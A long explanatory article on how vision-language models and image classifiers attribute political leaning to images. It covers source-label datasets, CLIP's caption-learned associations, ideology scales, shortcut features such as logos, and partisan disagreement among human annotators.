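# How multimodal models attribute political values and ideology to images

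## What does it mean to attribute political values to an image?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and summarise news pictures. While doing this, the models also make political judgements, for example that a rally looks conservative, that a mural stands for solidarity, or that the woman in a portrait probably votes for the left. Each of these judgements is a value attribution, meaning a statement that an image, its maker or a person in it holds or expresses some value or ideology. Some users ask for such statements directly, and others get them in the middle of a description without asking.

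Whether a value attribution is right depends on what it is about, which is less obvious than it looks.

### Five questions about one photograph

If someone shows a model a photograph of soldiers standing along a border wall and asks "What are its politics?", the question can be read in at least five ways.

An image's source leaning is the political side of the newspaper, party or politician that published it, which can be checked against a record. *Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images* (Xi, Ma and colleagues, 2019) labels Facebook photographs from members of the US Congress with the party of the member who posted them. Datasets of news images do the same with the leaning of the outlet. Such a label is correct even when nobody could guess it from the picture, because it describes the publisher and may have little to do with what the picture shows. *Decoding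 Visual Sentiment of Political Imagery* (Gasparyan and Sirotkina, 2024) reproduces a picture from the 2018 migrant caravans that ran in the conservative magazine National Review, but the photographer worked for Reuters, a news agency that sells to outlets of every leaning. If a left-wing site had run the same picture, its source leaning would have been left-wing.

Soldiers in a photograph know what they believe, but a model can't establish it from the photograph alone. Their uniforms are weak evidence, since soldiers stand where they are ordered to. Checking the model's answer would require the soldiers' own testimony or, for a politician, a voting record. Researchers who can't interview the people in their images use data about groups instead. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) showed models images of the same person in different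 religious, national and economic settings and asked for the person's moral, ethical and political values. They then compared the answers with what members of the matching groups report in surveys. This comparison can show that a model is wrong about how groups differ, but it can't show that the model is right about a particular person.

Audience evaluation means how favourably a given group of viewers rates an image, and it is measured by asking them. Gasparyan and Sirotkina had Democrats and Republicans rate 816 immigration pictures. The average Republican rating was negative for 212 of the pictures, and the average Democratic rating was negative for 32. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) separates factual tasks, such as judging whether a crowd is present, from evaluative tasks, which ask what the picture means to different people. Factual tasks have a correct answer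 that does not depend on the observer. A statement such as "Republicans rate this picture at 2.8 out of 7" can also be checked, like any other survey result, but there is no correct answer to how favourable a picture is if no audience is named.

One way to attribute political values to an image is to ask which moral concerns it depicts. Soldiers suggest authority and perhaps loyalty. If the image also showed a child at the foot of a wall, it would suggest care for the vulnerable too. To label such images, researchers draw up a list of concerns, write instructions, and treat the label their annotators (the people who label images for a dataset) agree on as correct. Neither an image's publication record nor an interview with the soldiers could settle the question instead. The answer is therefore correct relative to a list and a group of annotators, and a different list could give a different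 answer without anyone having made a mistake.

*What stance does the model itself take?* Here the image is only a stimulus for testing the model. Suppose the model's description of the wall dwells on security and never mentions the people on the other side. One such description proves little, so auditors collect many. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) lists the key facts that a faithful answer must convey for each image, then compares those lists with descriptions from nine models that were asked only to describe what they saw. With 200 core images, two prompt languages and three random seeds, the nine models produced 10,800 descriptions.

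*VISTA* (2026) relies more on the wording of its questions. It gives each model ten neutral prompts on each of 19 topics, including immigration policy. The prompts range from "What is depicted in this image?" to "What are the main arguments on each side of this issue?" Two authors first removed any prompt with leading or value-laden language. LLaVA-NeXT stood out for what it attributed to demographic groups, and Phi-3.5-Vision for selective refusal. Both designs give the question a testable answer, though not a wholly neutral one. Someone has to decide which facts about a border wall a faithful description must include, and people on different sides of the immigration debate would choose different ones.

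The reply "conservative" could therefore be true on only one of the five readings. A liberal newspaper might print the picture above a critical story, Republicans might rate it favorably, and the soldiers might hold different political views.

### From pixels to a verdict

To arrive at the word "conservative", a model first cuts the photograph into small squares, called patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels as an example. At that size, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a vision encoder, a neural network that repeatedly revises each vector using information from all the others. After a few rounds, the vector for a patch of green cloth also contains information about the rifle and the concrete next to it.

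A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector in its own space, so a connector has to link the two kinds of vectors. In LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector is a single trained matrix, W. Multiplying the vision encoder's output, Z, by this matrix gives H = W·Z, a sequence of visual tokens with the same number of dimensions as the word vectors. The language model then processes these visual tokens much as it would process text next to the user's question. Other designs use more elaborate connectors, such as extra layers through which the language model draws on the visual vectors while it writes.

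The answer comes out one token at a time. If v stands for the visual tokens and q for the question, the model gives an answer t₁, t₂, … tₙ the probability

p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | v, q, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | v, q, t₁, … tₙ₋₁)

and picks each next token from the corresponding distribution. "Conservative" appears because it was a likely continuation, given those visual tokens and that wording. Nothing in this procedure selects one of the five readings. If the prompt does not do it, whatever the model absorbed in training will, and there is no guarantee that it will settle on the same reading when the user rephrases the question.

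### What CLIP learned from captions

Some of the political associations may already be in the image vectors before they reach the language model. LLaVA uses the vision encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and many other models use CLIP's encoder or one trained similarly.

Earlier vision systems learned to sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead gave CLIP 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them, and trained it to predict which caption goes with which image. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. For every image i and every caption j in the batch, the system computes a similarity s(i, j), the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

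p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ)

τ is a learned number that controls how strongly the probabilities are concentrated on the best match. The penalty for image i is −log p(i | i), which is small when the image's own caption gets a high probability. The system also computes this penalty from captions to images and averages the two. Lowering the average makes the images and captions in the N true pairs more similar and those in the N² − N false pairs less similar.

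Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so a caption like "soldiers outdoors" will fit many pictures in a batch. Matching each picture to the right caption therefore trains the encoder to use anything in the pixels that helps predict how people wrote about the scene, and how people write about a border depends partly on their politics. Vo describes an image and its caption as two projections of one underlying state of the world. That works well for a dog on a sofa, but a caption that contains "invasion" or "families seeking safety" also carries its writer's opinion, and the matching task cannot separate that opinion from the scene. Sirotkina contrasts CLIP, which encodes symbolic associations that come from captions, with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone.

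Measuring how much of what is in the captions ends up in the model requires the correlation coefficient r, a statistic that will come up often. It measures how closely the relation between two quantities follows a straight line. An r of 1 means that all the points lie on a rising line, −1 means that they all lie on a falling line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit from the other accounts for, so an r of 0.84 corresponds to about 71 percent.

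Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs that other groups have used to train open versions of CLIP. In images whose captions contain any of 63 words related to crime, men appeared 57 percent more often than in the whole collection, and people whom a classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared 206 percent more often, while people it labelled White appeared 22 percent less often. Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether gender associations in the captions carry over to CLIP. For more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they compared how often captions containing the word accompany pictures of women rather than men with how much closer CLIP places the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending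 on the set of test images.

This is strong evidence that CLIP inherits associations from captions, but the evidence is about gender. The results for race were inconclusive because the captions contained too few examples, and Girrbach and colleagues did not test party or ideology.

The evidence on politics itself is different and more anecdotal. In March 2021 OpenAI published a study of individual neurons in CLIP, the units that make up its network, and the images that most activate each one. One neuron that the researchers labelled "immigration" responds to Latin America. Another, for the Middle East, is associated with terrorism. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a Donald Trump neuron from the same study, which responds to photographs and caricatures of Trump, to MAGA caps and to the words "The Wall". No one put these links in by hand.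 Such an encoder could plausibly pass on more about the soldiers at the border than men, rifles and concrete, though a few striking neurons in one 2021 model cannot show how often that happens.

### The scales behind the labels

Calling an image "conservative" also requires a scale, most commonly the one from left to right. Xi and colleagues take their definition from political psychology, in which people on the left tend to favour social change and reject inequality, while people on the right tend to resist change and accept inequality. The researchers therefore expected flags and military equipment to be more common in Republicans' photographs, and protesters and low-wage workers to be more common in Democrats'. Depictions of the military were indeed among the most predictive elements, which would push the photograph of the wall to the right. But this is a difference in frequency, as Democrats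 also pose with soldiers.

DW-NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s, uses roll-call votes to give each member of the US Congress a numerical ideological position. The method assumes that each legislator has a preferred point in a space of one or two dimensions and is more likely to vote for the outcome closer to it. It then estimates the positions that best fit the votes. Voteview's *About the project* explains that legislators with similar voting records end up close together. The main dimension runs from liberal, near −1, to conservative, near +1, and predicts about 83 percent of individual votes on its own. A second dimension, for issues that split the parties internally, adds only two percentage points.

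Xi and colleagues call these scores the "gold standard" for estimating ideology, which is fair for legislators, but the scores have limits as labels for images. According to Voteview's *Data* (2021), the standard estimate assumes one fixed position for a member's entire career, so a photograph from a first campaign and one from thirty years later get the same score. The score also describes the legislator, so a picture can only be given the score of whoever posted it, and the soldiers have no score.

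Two other scales come from psychology and measure values instead of party politics. Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory of basic values names ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Openness to change is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). A supporter of the border wall might see security in the photograph, while an opponent might see a violation of universalism, the concern for the welfare of all people.

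Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into categories, which Howard and colleagues list as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity), with liberty as a sixth in the newest version. Care and fairness are called the "individualizing" foundations because they concern the rights and welfare of individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the "binding" foundations because they help hold families, tribes and nations together.

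The link to ideology goes back to *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009), in which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek asked people which considerations matter when judging right and wrong, whether they agreed with various moral statements, and how much money it would take for them to break a moral rule. Liberals put care and fairness well above the other three foundations, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly over all five. Howard and colleagues recount that the pattern also appeared in sermons, with conservative Baptist sermons containing more language of authority and purity than liberal Unitarian ones.

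This finding concerns averages over people, so it does not support reading a picture that depicts authority as a conservative picture. The conservatives it covers also care about harm and fairness, so a "care" label is weak evidence of who would post or like an image. A moral foundation also doesn't determine which political side an image supports. An image can evoke care for a migrant child at the border wall or for the victim of a smuggling gang, and it can depict loyalty on a union picket line or in a barracks. The inference is even weaker outside the United States. Howard and colleagues cite a study of 25 populations whose results challenged the split between individualizing and binding foundations.

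## Can a model tell which political side an image came from?

Because the political leanings of news outlets are already on record, a researcher with a list of outlets can label a million photographs by source without looking at any of them. These labels made it possible to train image classifiers at scale, and the classifiers perform better than chance. It is less clear what they have learned that lets them answer correctly.

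### A million news photographs

Thomas and Kovashka (2019), in *Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data*, tried to predict source leaning, which they call an image's political bias. They took the leanings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets from extreme left to extreme right, and excluded outlets in the centre. They then searched the remaining sites for contested topics such as immigration, welfare and terrorism, and collected 1,861,336 images and 1,559,004 articles.

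Many of the images were copies, because outlets cover the same events. If the same picture turned up in both training and testing, a model could score well by remembering it. To prevent this, Thomas and Kovashka compared the images' feature vectors, set a threshold for near-duplicates after inspecting hundreds of matches, and kept one picture from each group, which left 1,079,588 images. If outlets on both sides had used a picture, it took the label of the side with more of them, so one used by one left-leaning and three right-leaning outlets was labeled "right". According to the later journal version of their paper, they broke ties at random. The label of a news agency photograph like the one from the migrant caravans can thus depend only on how many outlets on each side used it, or even on chance, and a model could not work that out from the pixels.

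The training had two stages. In the first, a standard image network (a ResNet) received an image x together with Ω(a), a list of 200 numbers summarising the accompanying article a, and learned to predict the outlet's side y:

f(x, Ω(a)) = y

In the second stage, Thomas and Kovashka removed the text, froze the layers that process the image, and trained a new linear classifier on top of them:

f′(x) = y

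The finished model takes only the image as input. During the first training stage, the article text already supplies the topic, which is meant to make the image layers learn what the text leaves out.

The model predicted the correct side for 71.2 percent of 75,148 unseen images. A plain network without the text stage reached 67.8 percent. Thomas and Kovashka also tried two-stage training without text, which reached 68.7 percent, so the articles account for about 2.5 of the 3.4 points gained. When the model could also use the article at test time, accuracy rose to 80.3 percent, but the article alone was slightly more accurate, at 82.5 percent.

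### What people see in the same pictures

Thomas and Kovashka asked at least three American crowd workers per image whether 3,237 of the images favoured the left, favoured the right or were unclear. Only 993 images, or 31 percent, got a majority for left or right.

On these images, the model agreed with the human majority 62.0 percent of the time, against 59.0 percent for the plain network. Both figures are unweighted averages over eight overlapping groups of 77 to 409 images, sorted by the cue workers said they used. Weighting the groups by size gives 61.0 and 60.4 percent, so the advantage from training with text almost disappears.

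The journal version adds a comparison that tells us more about the labels than about the model, in which workers judged an image alone and then again after seeing its article. Of 736 first judgements, 515 were "unclear". Of the 221 that picked a side, 118 (53 percent) matched the source, barely better than chance. After workers had seen the article, 377 judgements picked a side and 271 of them (72 percent) matched. Thomas and Kovashka conclude that their labels capture a meaningful notion of bias. That seems right for an image together with its article, but the same numbers suggest that people mostly can't tell a source's leaning from the image alone. When workers saw only the images from right-leaning outlets, they called them left 54 times and right 36 times.

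The majority label also hides any disagreement between partisans, which is what the classifier built by Sirotkina tries to predict.

### One photograph of a legislator, or 150

Politicians choose their own pictures to promote themselves, so their politics might be easier to see than a news outlet's. The Facebook study by Xi and colleagues tested this. Their collection covered 319 members of Congress, but women and non-white members were unevenly split between the parties, so a classifier could have done well using only gender and race. Xi and colleagues therefore kept only white men, 68 from each party, with 150 photographs per man. They also removed infographics, which Democrats posted more often, and put no politician in both the training and test sets.

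The network identified the correct party from a single photograph 59.28 percent of the time. With its scores averaged over all of a politician's photographs, it identified the correct party for 112 of the 136 men, or 82.35 percent.

The second number sounds far more impressive, but it is lower than it would be if each photograph were a separate piece of evidence. Suppose that 150 guesses were independent, each with a 0.5928 chance of being right, and that the majority decided. The chance of at least 76 correct guesses is

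Σ C(150, k) × 0.5928ᵏ × 0.4072¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 76 to 150,

which comes to about 99 percent. On average 89 of the guesses would be right, with a standard deviation of 6, so a drop to 75 would be rare. An accuracy of 82 percent is what about 25 independent guesses would give.

One politician's photographs are not independent, because they show the same district, the same kinds of event and the same habits of whoever runs the account. If a Democrat poses with soldiers every week, the hundredth picture will look as Republican to the model as the first, and adding more pictures only makes it more confident in the wrong answer. The rise from 59 to 82 percent therefore applies to classifying whole accounts, and any single photograph remains as hard to classify as before.

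People did no better with single photographs. Xi and colleagues used two photographs of each man, showed each one to 50 people who did not recognise him, and took the majority answer. The majority was right for 61.0 percent of the 272 photographs and the model for 63.6 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. People and the model made different mistakes. The model classified a group in red T-shirts as Republicans, while people could read the logo on the shirts and see that these were volunteers for the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. People relied on stereotypes, such as the assumption that Black people in a picture indicate a Democrat.

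Xi and colleagues also compared each man's average score with his DW-NOMINATE score. The correlation was 0.67 across both parties, but only 0.26 among Democrats and 0.23 among Republicans, which means the model's scores account for about 7 and 5 percent of the variation within each party. Since the two parties lie far apart on the scale, a model that can tell Democrats from Republicans gets a high overall correlation even if it can't tell moderates from radicals within a party. Xi and colleagues describe the model's output as a measure of ideology, which claims much more than these figures support.

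### More pictures, and more kinds of picture

In *Examining Similar and Ideologically Correlated Imagery in Online Political Communication*, Joshi and Buntain (2021) collected 486,604 images that 617 members of Congress had posted on Twitter, keeping infographics, screenshots, documents and cartoons in the set. They turned each image into a vector using networks trained for object recognition, averaged the vectors for each member, and fitted a regression to predict the member's DW-NOMINATE score. For members held out of training, the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.85 overall, 0.53 among Democrats and 0.29 among Republicans.

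These numbers are higher than those of Xi and colleagues, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Joshi and Buntain did not restrict their sample to white men, so gender and race could help the regression. The format of a post could also help. When they sorted the images into eight clusters, members who shared many infographics and documents tended to be liberal, while members who shared flags, football games and Fourth of July pictures tended to be conservative. A chart's subject, such as the minimum wage, can indicate its author's politics, but an object-recognition network may be relying on the fact that the image is a chart.

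Joshi and Buntain warn that images can look similar but differ in meaning. They gave crowd workers 800 pairs of images that one of the networks had rated as highly similar. A majority of workers agreed on a description for 605 pairs, and in 46 of those the two images looked alike but meant different things. Screenshots of bills and letters are typical examples, since two of them can look nearly identical but carry opposite messages. A CNN newscast can also resemble one on Fox News.

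In a follow-up, *Exploiting the Right*, Joshi and Buntain (2022) applied the method to accounts that Twitter had linked to state influence campaigns. They trained two models on about 20 images from each of 705 congressional accounts, then scored accounts from campaigns attributed to Iran, Russia, China and Venezuela. All four campaigns scored as moderately conservative on average. Their averages on the DW-NOMINATE scale were between 0.14 and 0.24 with one model and between 0.08 and 0.11 with the other.

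This is weak evidence of a conservative strategy. A regression applied to unfamiliar pictures tends to produce estimates close to the average of its training data, which was 0.05 for the politicians. The second model's estimates are all within 0.06 of that. The models also fit the politicians suspiciously well, with R² (the share of variation explained) at 0.87 and 0.89, and Joshi and Buntain describe no test on held-out accounts.

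### How much the words add

Results from news photographs had already suggested that articles reveal more about political side than pictures do. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022) examined this on a finer scale in *Late Fusion with Triplet Margin Objective for Multimodal Ideology Prediction and Analysis*. They took 12,471 articles from 25 outlets on AllSides, a website that rates news sources as left, lean left, center, lean right or right, and had models choose among the five labels.

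With only an article's cover image, the best model was right 49.3 percent of the time. With only the text, a language model was right 85.1 percent of the time. The best combination reached 89.0 percent. It used "late fusion", in which one network encodes the text and another encodes the image before a further component lets each draw on the other. Qiu and colleagues also gave this system extra training on triplets of news items: an anchor a, an item p with the same leaning and an item n with a different one. The penalty for each triplet is

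max(0, ‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + α)

where the double bars stand for the distance between two items' vectors. The penalty falls to zero once n is farther from the anchor than p is, by at least the margin α. Training on it therefore groups the items by leaning.

The pictures account for only part of the gain of almost four points, since adding images without the extra training improved on text alone by less than two points. Images matter more when there is little text, as on Reddit, where Qiu and colleagues had only a short post title with each picture.

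| Study and task | Image alone | Text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Kovashka: left or right outlet | 71.2% | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| Qiu and colleagues: five AllSides ratings | 49.3% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues: left or right Reddit forum | 70.9% | 76.8% | 81.7% |
| Qiu and colleagues: left or right politician on Twitter | 62.5% | 78.8% | 79.9% |
| Xi and colleagues: party of a legislator, one photo | 59.3% | – | – |

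The rows are not directly comparable because a five-way choice is harder than a two-way one. But text alone beats the image alone in every dataset that has both. Some of that advantage may come from recognising the outlet instead of its politics. Thomas and Kovashka suspect that their text model used author names and page headers, and the AllSides data has only 25 outlets, so a model could also recognise them by their house style. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels assume each source is politically consistent, although a left-leaning post can appear in a conservative forum.

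### Logos, faces and coastlines

A shortcut is a feature that predicts an image's source but reveals little about what the picture conveys, and a logo is the obvious example. Thomas and Kovashka mapped which parts of an image their model relied on, and the maps highlighted logos and the faces of public figures. In one picture, the model used the PBS logo and ignored the lesser-known person beside it. Results on the images where workers had themselves relied on a logo fit this pattern. The plain network agreed with people on those images 54.5 percent of the time, and a version that could read text in the image agreed 66.2 percent of the time, though there were only 77 such images.

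Reading the logo is a good way to identify an image's source, but it doesn't involve interpreting the rest of the picture. The logo can sometimes even mislead a model about who published the image, because a left-leaning site can run a still from Fox News in order to attack it.

Workers relied most often on known faces, in 409 images, and on those images the model's answers matched people's only 52.1 percent of the time. Workers tended to assume that a picture of Trump leans right. But Qiu and colleagues found that outlets tend to show more of the politicians they oppose, so right-leaning media ran more pictures of Obama. A person who goes by the politician's party and a model that has learned which outlets publish which politicians will then give opposite answers, because the person correctly identifies the politician's side and the model the outlet's.

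Topic is a subtler shortcut. Thomas and Kovashka reduced topic differences by searching for the same topics on both sides, but protests, Hollywood and art were still more common in the left-leaning images. In the legislators' photographs, the labels most strongly associated with Democrats were "sea", "shore", "coast" and "ocean". The sea appeared in 1.3 percent of Democrats' pictures and 0.3 percent of Republicans'. Xi and colleagues interpret such scenes as a sign of concern for the environment, but a simpler explanation is that many Democrats represent coastal districts. "Livestock", a label associated with Republicans, probably also has little to do with values.

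Some evidence suggests that these models do more than memorise publishers. Thomas and Kovashka removed all of one outlet's pictures from the training data, then tested the model on that outlet. Accuracy on CNN fell only from 87.3 to 86.6 percent, though it fell from 68.5 to 62.8 on Newsmax and from 60.7 to 56.6 on Breitbart. The model had evidently learned something that carries over between outlets. But topics and famous faces also carry over, so the test doesn't show whether what the model learned is political.

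Comparing pictures of the same people isolates portrayal better. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) does this for 30 prominent politicians at 20 news outlets over a decade, using generated counterfactual images. Fox News, Newsmax and the Daily Mail tended to choose pictures that favoured Republicans, while The New York Times, The Washington Post and USA Today tended to choose pictures that favoured Democrats. This is good reason to think that outlets' picture choices carry a political signal, at least over many images of well-known people. But these results describe outlets and don't justify inferring a political leaning from a single photograph.

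### Few tests of current models

All the classifiers in the table date from 2022 or earlier and were trained on source labels. A current vision-language model would get an image and a question, without that training. Few studies directly test whether these models can name the side an image came from. *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* (2025) reuses Thomas and Kovashka's dataset, but it fine-tunes an image classifier on the labels, as earlier work did. Studies that probe models' internals with politicians' tweets measure what a model encodes rather than what it answers.

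Related tasks suggest that a model may judge an image's politics partly by recognising its source. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), GPT-4o judged the ideology of news and videos from text, without any examples, and was right 50 to 69 percent of the time depending on the dataset. Its accuracy improved when the prompt included the source and a description. The paper notes that a model that knows an outlet's reputation can simply report it. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) found that vision-language models that read news as images rely on a strong prior about the credibility of the outlet they can see. This finding concerns credibility, not ideology, but a model that knows an outlet well enough to judge its credibility could also use that knowledge to guess its politics.

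Without such help, models have struggled. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection* (2025) tested four models on judging the stance of tweets with pictures, and three did significantly worse with the image alone than when given the tweet's text. *ArPoMeme* (2026) tested three models on detecting signs of polarisation in 549 Arabic political memes. One caught every hostile meme because it labelled all the memes hostile, and none could reliably recognise a call to action. Both studies used fairly small open models, so they may understate what the best systems can do. *IRON-Meme* (2026) reports that the newer Gemini-3.6-flash consistently beat human evaluators at identifying who appears in political memes from Reddit and in what role. It attributes this to vision-language models' background knowledge, which lets them catch references that people miss.

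Source prediction is a worse test of political reading than it was in 2019, because current models can recognise more logos and politicians and may have been trained on the same photographs and their articles. Any of these could explain a high score on the old datasets. To test how a model reads the politics of an image, researchers would have to hide logos and text, use pictures published after the model was trained, and compare pictures of the same person or event.

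### Counting candidates

Political scientists already use vision-language models on campaign pictures, mostly for narrower tasks than identifying a political side. In *Seeing Candidates at Scale*, Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff (2026) studied 1,424 Instagram stories and 547 posts from the 2021 German federal election. They asked the May 2024 version of GPT-4o whether a picture showed a party's leading candidate and how many people were in focus. They compared its answers with those of human annotators using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. GPT-4o scored 0.89 on stories and 0.91 on posts for finding the candidate, and 0.86 and 0.93 for counting people. FaceNet512, a specialised face-recognition system, scored 0.74 and 0.87 for finding the candidate. It missed half of the stories that showed Annalena Baerbock of the Greens, who often wore a face mask.

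These are strong results on questions with a factual answer, such as whether Olaf Scholz is in a picture. Annotators can check such answers, and those in this study agreed closely. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues never asked GPT-4o whether a picture was left-wing. They didn't need to, since they knew whose account it came from, and their prompt gave the model the candidate's name and party. That wording also usually kept GPT-4o from refusing to identify a person, though it still refused in a few cases, even with clear portraits.

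Other recent projects also classify what images show but take political position from another source. *Perceive, Refine, Reason* (2026) codes 103,920 Facebook images from members of Congress for visible features such as flags, formal clothes and public speaking, and takes each member's party from the record. *Adapting Public Personas* (2025) uses a vision-language model to sort legislators' photographs into official, campaign, policy and personal categories. It measures political stance from the text of the posts, which language models rate from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

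## Do people agree about what a political image conveys?

Agreement depends on the question. Annotators mostly agree on whether Olaf Scholz appears in a campaign photograph, but Democrats and Republicans often disagree on whether a photograph portrays migrants favorably. Researchers turn such answers into labels for training and scoring models, so they have to decide what to do when the answers conflict.

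### Mistakes, missing context and real differences

Sirotkina lists five common sources of disagreement between annotators. Better methods can reduce four of them: overlapping categories, blurred or incomplete pictures, instructions or answer options that keep people from saying what they think, and differences in annotators' skill at tasks that have a right answer. The fifth is the annotator's identity, such as party, race or gender. Clearer instructions don't remove this disagreement, because the annotators understand the task but evaluate the picture differently. Sirotkina describes a continuum between these two kinds of disagreement, and a single picture can produce both.

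Some disagreement can be reduced, such as disagreement caused by missing context. *ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017) studied how political stance labels change with the information researchers give annotators. Context also mattered for the crowd workers who mostly called news images "unclear" until they saw the accompanying articles.

Another check is to ask the same person again. If an annotator calls a picture of a border wall negative in March and positive in April, a disagreement with a colleague may not reflect a real difference of opinion. *Consistency is Key* (2023) uses the term intra-annotator agreement for how well one person's repeated answers match, and found in a systematic review that researchers in natural language processing rarely report it. They usually report only agreement between annotators, which can't distinguish an unstable answer from a firm minority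 view.

High agreement among annotators can also mislead. In their study plan, *Labeler Characteristics Bias*, Casas and Williams (2022) note that researchers move on once agreement is satisfactory. But if nine of ten annotators are Democrats, they can agree closely and still produce a partisan label. Casas and Williams expected training to reduce such biases substantially in some tasks and less in others.

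Even when labels vary with the labeller's identity, the variation may not reflect a difference of perspective. In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks* (Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024), 98 people from seven ethnic groups guessed the incomes of people in portraits on a scale from low to high. The 56 people in the portraits had described their own ethnicity and sex, which improved on an earlier version of the experiment, *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* (2023). The guesses varied with the labeller's ethnicity, but they varied more with the ethnicity of the person in the portrait, and that pattern did not differ significantly between groups of labellers. The groups shared many stereotypes, so recruiting more diverse labellers would not have removed these stereotypes.

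In a second experiment, 210 crowd workers drew boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in street scenes. Accuracy again varied with the workers' ethnicity, even though the edges of these objects are not a matter of political opinion. Haliburton and colleagues suggest that working conditions may explain some of this, and they warn against concluding that some groups are better labellers. They did not ask about politics in either experiment. Still, the result is evidence against treating every difference between groups as a legitimate point of view.

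### How the labeller's party changes a finding

The most direct evidence on political labels comes from *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (Webb Williams, Casas and colleagues, 2025), which studied images from the United States and text from the Netherlands. On a range of tasks, annotators' gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels. *Whose truth is it anyway* reports similar results from a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands and a close replication in the United States. In both, annotators' ideology and political knowledge affected how they judged political stances.

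These differences carry over into whatever researchers do with the labels. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether angry pictures of a protest bring more people to the cause, and fits

mobilisation = a + b × anger + other factors

Annotators assign the anger score, so if Democrats see anger in one set of pictures and Republicans see it in another, the same protest gives two values of b. A researcher who didn't record the annotators' party won't know that the result depends on whose labels were used. According to Sirotkina's summary, Webb Williams and colleagues' regression results on protest mobilisation shifted depending on whether the labels came from Democrats or Republicans, and from men or women.

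They consider three remedies, which give different answers for the same picture. If eight Democrats rate a photograph 5 out of 7 on average and two Republicans rate it 3, the plain average is 4.6. The first remedy is to weight the two parties equally, to match an evenly divided population, which gives 4.0. The second is to estimate how far each group's ratings usually lie from the others' and adjust every label by that amount. The third is to keep both the 5 and the 3 and model the groups separately.

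The collection that Sirotkina obtained from this project has 7,543 pictures but only about 19,800 annotations, or two to three per picture. That is enough to show that Democrats and Republicans differ on average over thousands of pictures, but not which pictures they disagree about, since many will have had no annotator from one of the parties.

### The same pictures, scored twice

Gasparyan and Sirotkina collected enough ratings to compare Democrats and Republicans on each picture. They ran two surveys, with 3,000 and 2,000 participants, in which each person rated ten of the 816 immigration pictures. They kept only the ratings from Democrats and Republicans and averaged them by party for each picture. A picture counted as negative for a party if its average was 3 or less out of 7, and as positive if it was 5 or more.

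Both parties' ratings were neutral for most of the 816 pictures (701 for Democrats and 547 for Republicans). The parties differed more on whether the people in the picture were dangerous or harmless. Democrats rated them as harmless in 303 pictures and Republicans in only 109. The two parties' scores were distributed similarly on whether the people looked vulnerable and whether the picture represented events accurately. Partisans can therefore largely agree that the migrants in a picture are vulnerable while disagreeing about whether they are a threat.

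The wording of the main question also matters, because it asked whether the image portrays its subjects "in a positive or negative light". A Republican who dislikes the caravans might rate a picture as positive because the photographer flattered the migrants, and a Democrat might rate one as negative because it makes them look menacing. The ratings therefore mix viewers' own attitudes toward the migrants with what they think the photographer's attitude was.

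Gasparyan and Sirotkina then trained neural networks to predict both parties' labels from the pixels. The early layers are shared, and the network then splits into one output for Democrats and one for Republicans. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

total error = w₁ × error on Democrats' labels + w₂ × error on Republicans' labels

The absolute difference between the two outputs, the Democratic and Republican scores, also serves as an index of how polarising a picture is. If Democrats give a picture 6 and Republicans give it 2, the index is 4. A conventional label, which averages the two scores, would mark the picture as neutral.

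Across five different splits of the data, the best network for this question predicted 85 percent of the Democratic labels and 65 percent of the Republican ones correctly, slightly less than a program that always answers "neutral" (86 and 67 percent). On the question about danger, the network beat this baseline for Democrats (64 against 60 percent) but not for Republicans (73 against 77). The study is therefore good evidence that the parties rate many pictures differently, but poor evidence that a network can predict those differences.

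### A classifier for disagreement

Sirotkina's 2026 classifier, Perspectivist Visual Political Sentiment (PVPS), predicts whether two given groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, will rate a picture differently, rather than how favourable the picture is. It learns from about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 images by 5,575 US adults, collected in four survey waves between 2022 and 2025. A typical image has about 65 ratings.

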